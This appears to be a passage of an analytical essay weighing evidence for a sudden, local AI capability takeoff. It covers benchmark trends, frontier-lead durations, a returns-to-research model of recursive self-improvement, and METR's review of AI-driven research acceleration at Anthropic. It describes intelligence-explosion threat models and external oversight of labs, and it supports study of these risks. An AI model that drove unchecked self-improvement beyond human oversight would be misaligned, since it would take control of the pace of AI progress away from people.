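Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of dozens of tests into one scale, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI found that from April 2024 the best score rose about 90% faster than it had over the previous two years. It also found that the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. The rise has been about 14 points a year, compared with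 six for models without that training. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, scored 167 in September 2026, about where that line would put it.

The change in 2024 resembles the superconductor case. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers was a compact idea that sped up all later progress but didn't produce a leap in the index. It didn't stay local for long either, because DeepSeek published R1 and the method behind it four months after OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

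The index shows slopes better than small jumps. Epoch's 90% interval for o1-mini, one of those first models, ran from 133 to 138, and five points is more than four months of progress. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new method that gives better-justified estimates of this uncertainty. Because the index's units are arbitrary, a straight line on it also can't show that the models' practical value has risen in a straight line.

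METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, uses a more concrete scale. A model's *time horizon* is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR estimates it by fitting a curve of success rate against task length, and the same curve gives a much shorter horizon for 80% reliability. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, released about nine months later, at 320 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, faster than in earlier years.

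The tasks are now almost too easy to measure the models. The January update raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and nearly all of the work is software engineering. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The test would barely distinguish a model with a 20-hour horizon from one with a month-long horizon, so this series would have been a poor way to detect a jump in 2026.

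The most dramatic rise of the year was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments that ARC Prize released in March 2026. People can solve all of them, but the best model at release scored 0.5%. ARC Prize measured Claude Opus 5 at 30% in July and GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% in September. On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9% with different supporting software that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its working text.

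Capability clearly jumped on this test, though the same model was on trend on Epoch's index. Both results can be right, because a test on which every model scores near zero can't measure the progress models make before they reach its threshold. Astra's 37-point gain from the software around it is also a reason for caution, because it shows that a score can jump without any change in the weights. Still, ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of generality than Go, because its designers intended the environments to be new to the models. Its results show that an ability that seemed completely absent in spring can be strong by autumn.

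### How long a lead lasts

It is easier to measure whether gains are local than whether they are sudden. Epoch AI's table of reasoning models shows o1-mini in first place for 96 days, o1 for 104 days, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for 16 days before OpenAI's o3 passed it. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that GPT-4 had led the index for longer than any model since. Since 2024, even the slower of the leading American companies have rarely been a year behind the trend.

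Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Chinese laboratories have released many of their best models openly, so the lag also roughly measures how quickly abilities reach people outside the leading companies. In October 2025 Epoch put the average lag of open models, whose weights anyone can download, at about three months.

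These short leads fit Hanson's picture much better than Yudkowsky's. One weakness of the leads as evidence about the future is that followers could stay the same number of months behind while falling further behind in ability. At the present rate of progress, a seven-month lead equals about eight points on the index, but it would equal about 16 if progress became twice as fast.

The other weakness is that the dates are release dates. By October 2026 Anthropic had finished training three models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, and had released none of them. A laboratory that uses its best model for its own research before selling it has a longer lead than release dates show.

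### When AI does the research

Yudkowsky's argument of 2008 about self-improvement turned on whether each gain produces a bigger or a smaller one. Economists have since put it in a form with a single number to estimate. Let *R* be all the research done so far, and *S* the level of software, meaning how much useful AI work a given amount of compute can do. Then suppose

S = R^r

where *r* measures the returns to research. If *r* is 1, doubling the total research doubles the software level. If AI systems do all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, research happens at a rate proportional to *S*:

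dR/dt = k × S = k × R^r

To double *S*, researchers must multiply *R* by 2^(1/r). Each doubling requires a larger increase in *R*, but research also goes faster, so the time it takes is proportional to R^(1−r). Each doubling of *S* therefore takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before, which is 0.89 times as long if *r* is 1.2 and 1.35 times as long if *r* is 0.7. The following results assume that the first doubling takes 12 months.

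| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 16 months | 12 months | 10.7 months |
| Fifth doubling | 39 months | 12 months | 7.6 months |
| Tenth doubling | 174 months | 12 months | 4.2 months |
| Ten doublings together | 53 years | 10 years | 6.3 years |

If *r* is above 1, the process speeds up until it reaches some physical limit, and if *r* is below 1, it slows down without ever stopping. The table also shows that an *r* above 1 isn't enough for foom, since a thousandfold improvement still takes more than six years when *r* is 1.2.

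The starting speed matters at least as much. If automating research shortened the first doubling to one month, an *r* of 1.2 would give the thousandfold improvement in a little over six months, and a rival seven months behind would be far outclassed. Even with an *r* of 0.7, software would become eight times as good in about four months, before the slowdown was obvious. Progress could therefore come in a burst large enough to matter even if *r* were below 1.

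Estimates of *r* vary too much to tell which column applies. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated in 2024 that it was about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, whose developers keep unusually complete records of their experiments. For AI software, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 in 2025, with a middle value of 1.2. They put the chance that automated research would fit more than three years of ordinary progress into one year at about 60%, and the chance that it would fit in more than ten years of progress at about 20%.

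The model also assumes that research requires only thinking. AI researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments, and experiments need chips. Suppose a tenfold increase in research labour, with the same chips, speeds up research by only a factor of 10^a, where *a* is between 0 and 1. Each doubling of software then takes 2^((1−ar)/r) times as long as the last, and progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1/a. If *a* is 0.5 and *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes 1.26 times as long as the last. Better software can ease the shortage of chips by letting each experiment use less compute, unless researchers have to test their ideas on models as large as the ones they mean to release.

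Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this limit in 2025 with data on staff and compute at four leading laboratories. When they counted all the compute available for research, they found that labour could readily replace compute, which would permit an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. When they assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, they found that labour could hardly replace compute, which would nearly rule out such an explosion. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, though the laboratories have data that would help answer the question.

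Davidson's earlier model, which also allowed for growth in the number of chips, gave an intermediate result. According to Astral Codex Ten, he predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, with clearly superhuman systems within another year. In this model, progress is continuous but very fast.

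### Evidence from inside the laboratories

By 2026 AI companies were publishing figures for how much of their research AI does. Anthropic said in September that Claude led 26% of its AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February, but the ratings came from Anthropic's own models. In *Research acceleration*, also from September, OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern" that could do tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to step in on more than half of its successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI hopes to have a full AI researcher by March 2028.

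Outsiders had reasons to be wary of such numbers. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its automated research posed little risk and found that the argument relied on a staff survey too small and too loosely worded to show much. METR added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them 20% faster.

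The best evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR studied internal data on released and unreleased models, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other things had mattered more in late 2025.

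The figure is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Most of the tests have clear right answers, unlike much research. The drop to 1.4 may mean that part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with rivals, which would also explain why Epoch's index of the best public models shows no such acceleration.

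The unreleased models also make a large difference. The blogger thezvi observed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing a single step up in spring 2026, when Claude Mythos arrived, and no change in the rate. That reading doesn't fit once the internal models are included. He noted that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, so the result surprised well-informed people.

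Anthropic's staff gave much higher numbers for themselves. Those using its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If 80% of the extra speed came from AI, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Taken at face value, these figures imply an *a* of only about 0.2, so progress could run away only if *r* were nearly 5 or higher. The true *a* is probably higher, because people overestimate their gains and because the staff had the best model for only part of the year. Even so, the gap between the twelvefold and 1.7-fold gains suggests that something other than the speed of individual researchers was limiting progress.

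METR reported no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This finding, METR's most worrying, bears on *a*, but readers can't examine the reasoning because Anthropic redacted it. The present speed-up is also weak evidence about *r*, because it comes from AI taking over a growing share of the work, which would make research faster for a while whether returns were above or below 1.

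Anthropic had described the situation more cautiously in public than in private. Its public August report said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version said the overall factor might be above 2, and gave figures from which METR calculated 1.97 on one leading indicator. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

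Sam McCandlish, who worked on the 2020 scaling laws and later co-founded Anthropic, accepted many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to tell by how much. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement defending the redactions. Anthropic withheld the causes of the speed-up partly because they were commercially sensitive and partly because publishing them could show others how to go faster.

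Google's transformer and DeepSeek's R1 spread because their makers published them. McCandlish was describing improvements that other laboratories could use and that Anthropic had decided to keep secret. These may well spread anyway, since researchers change jobs and competitors often have the same idea. But past leads were short partly because companies published their work, and companies can stop doing that.
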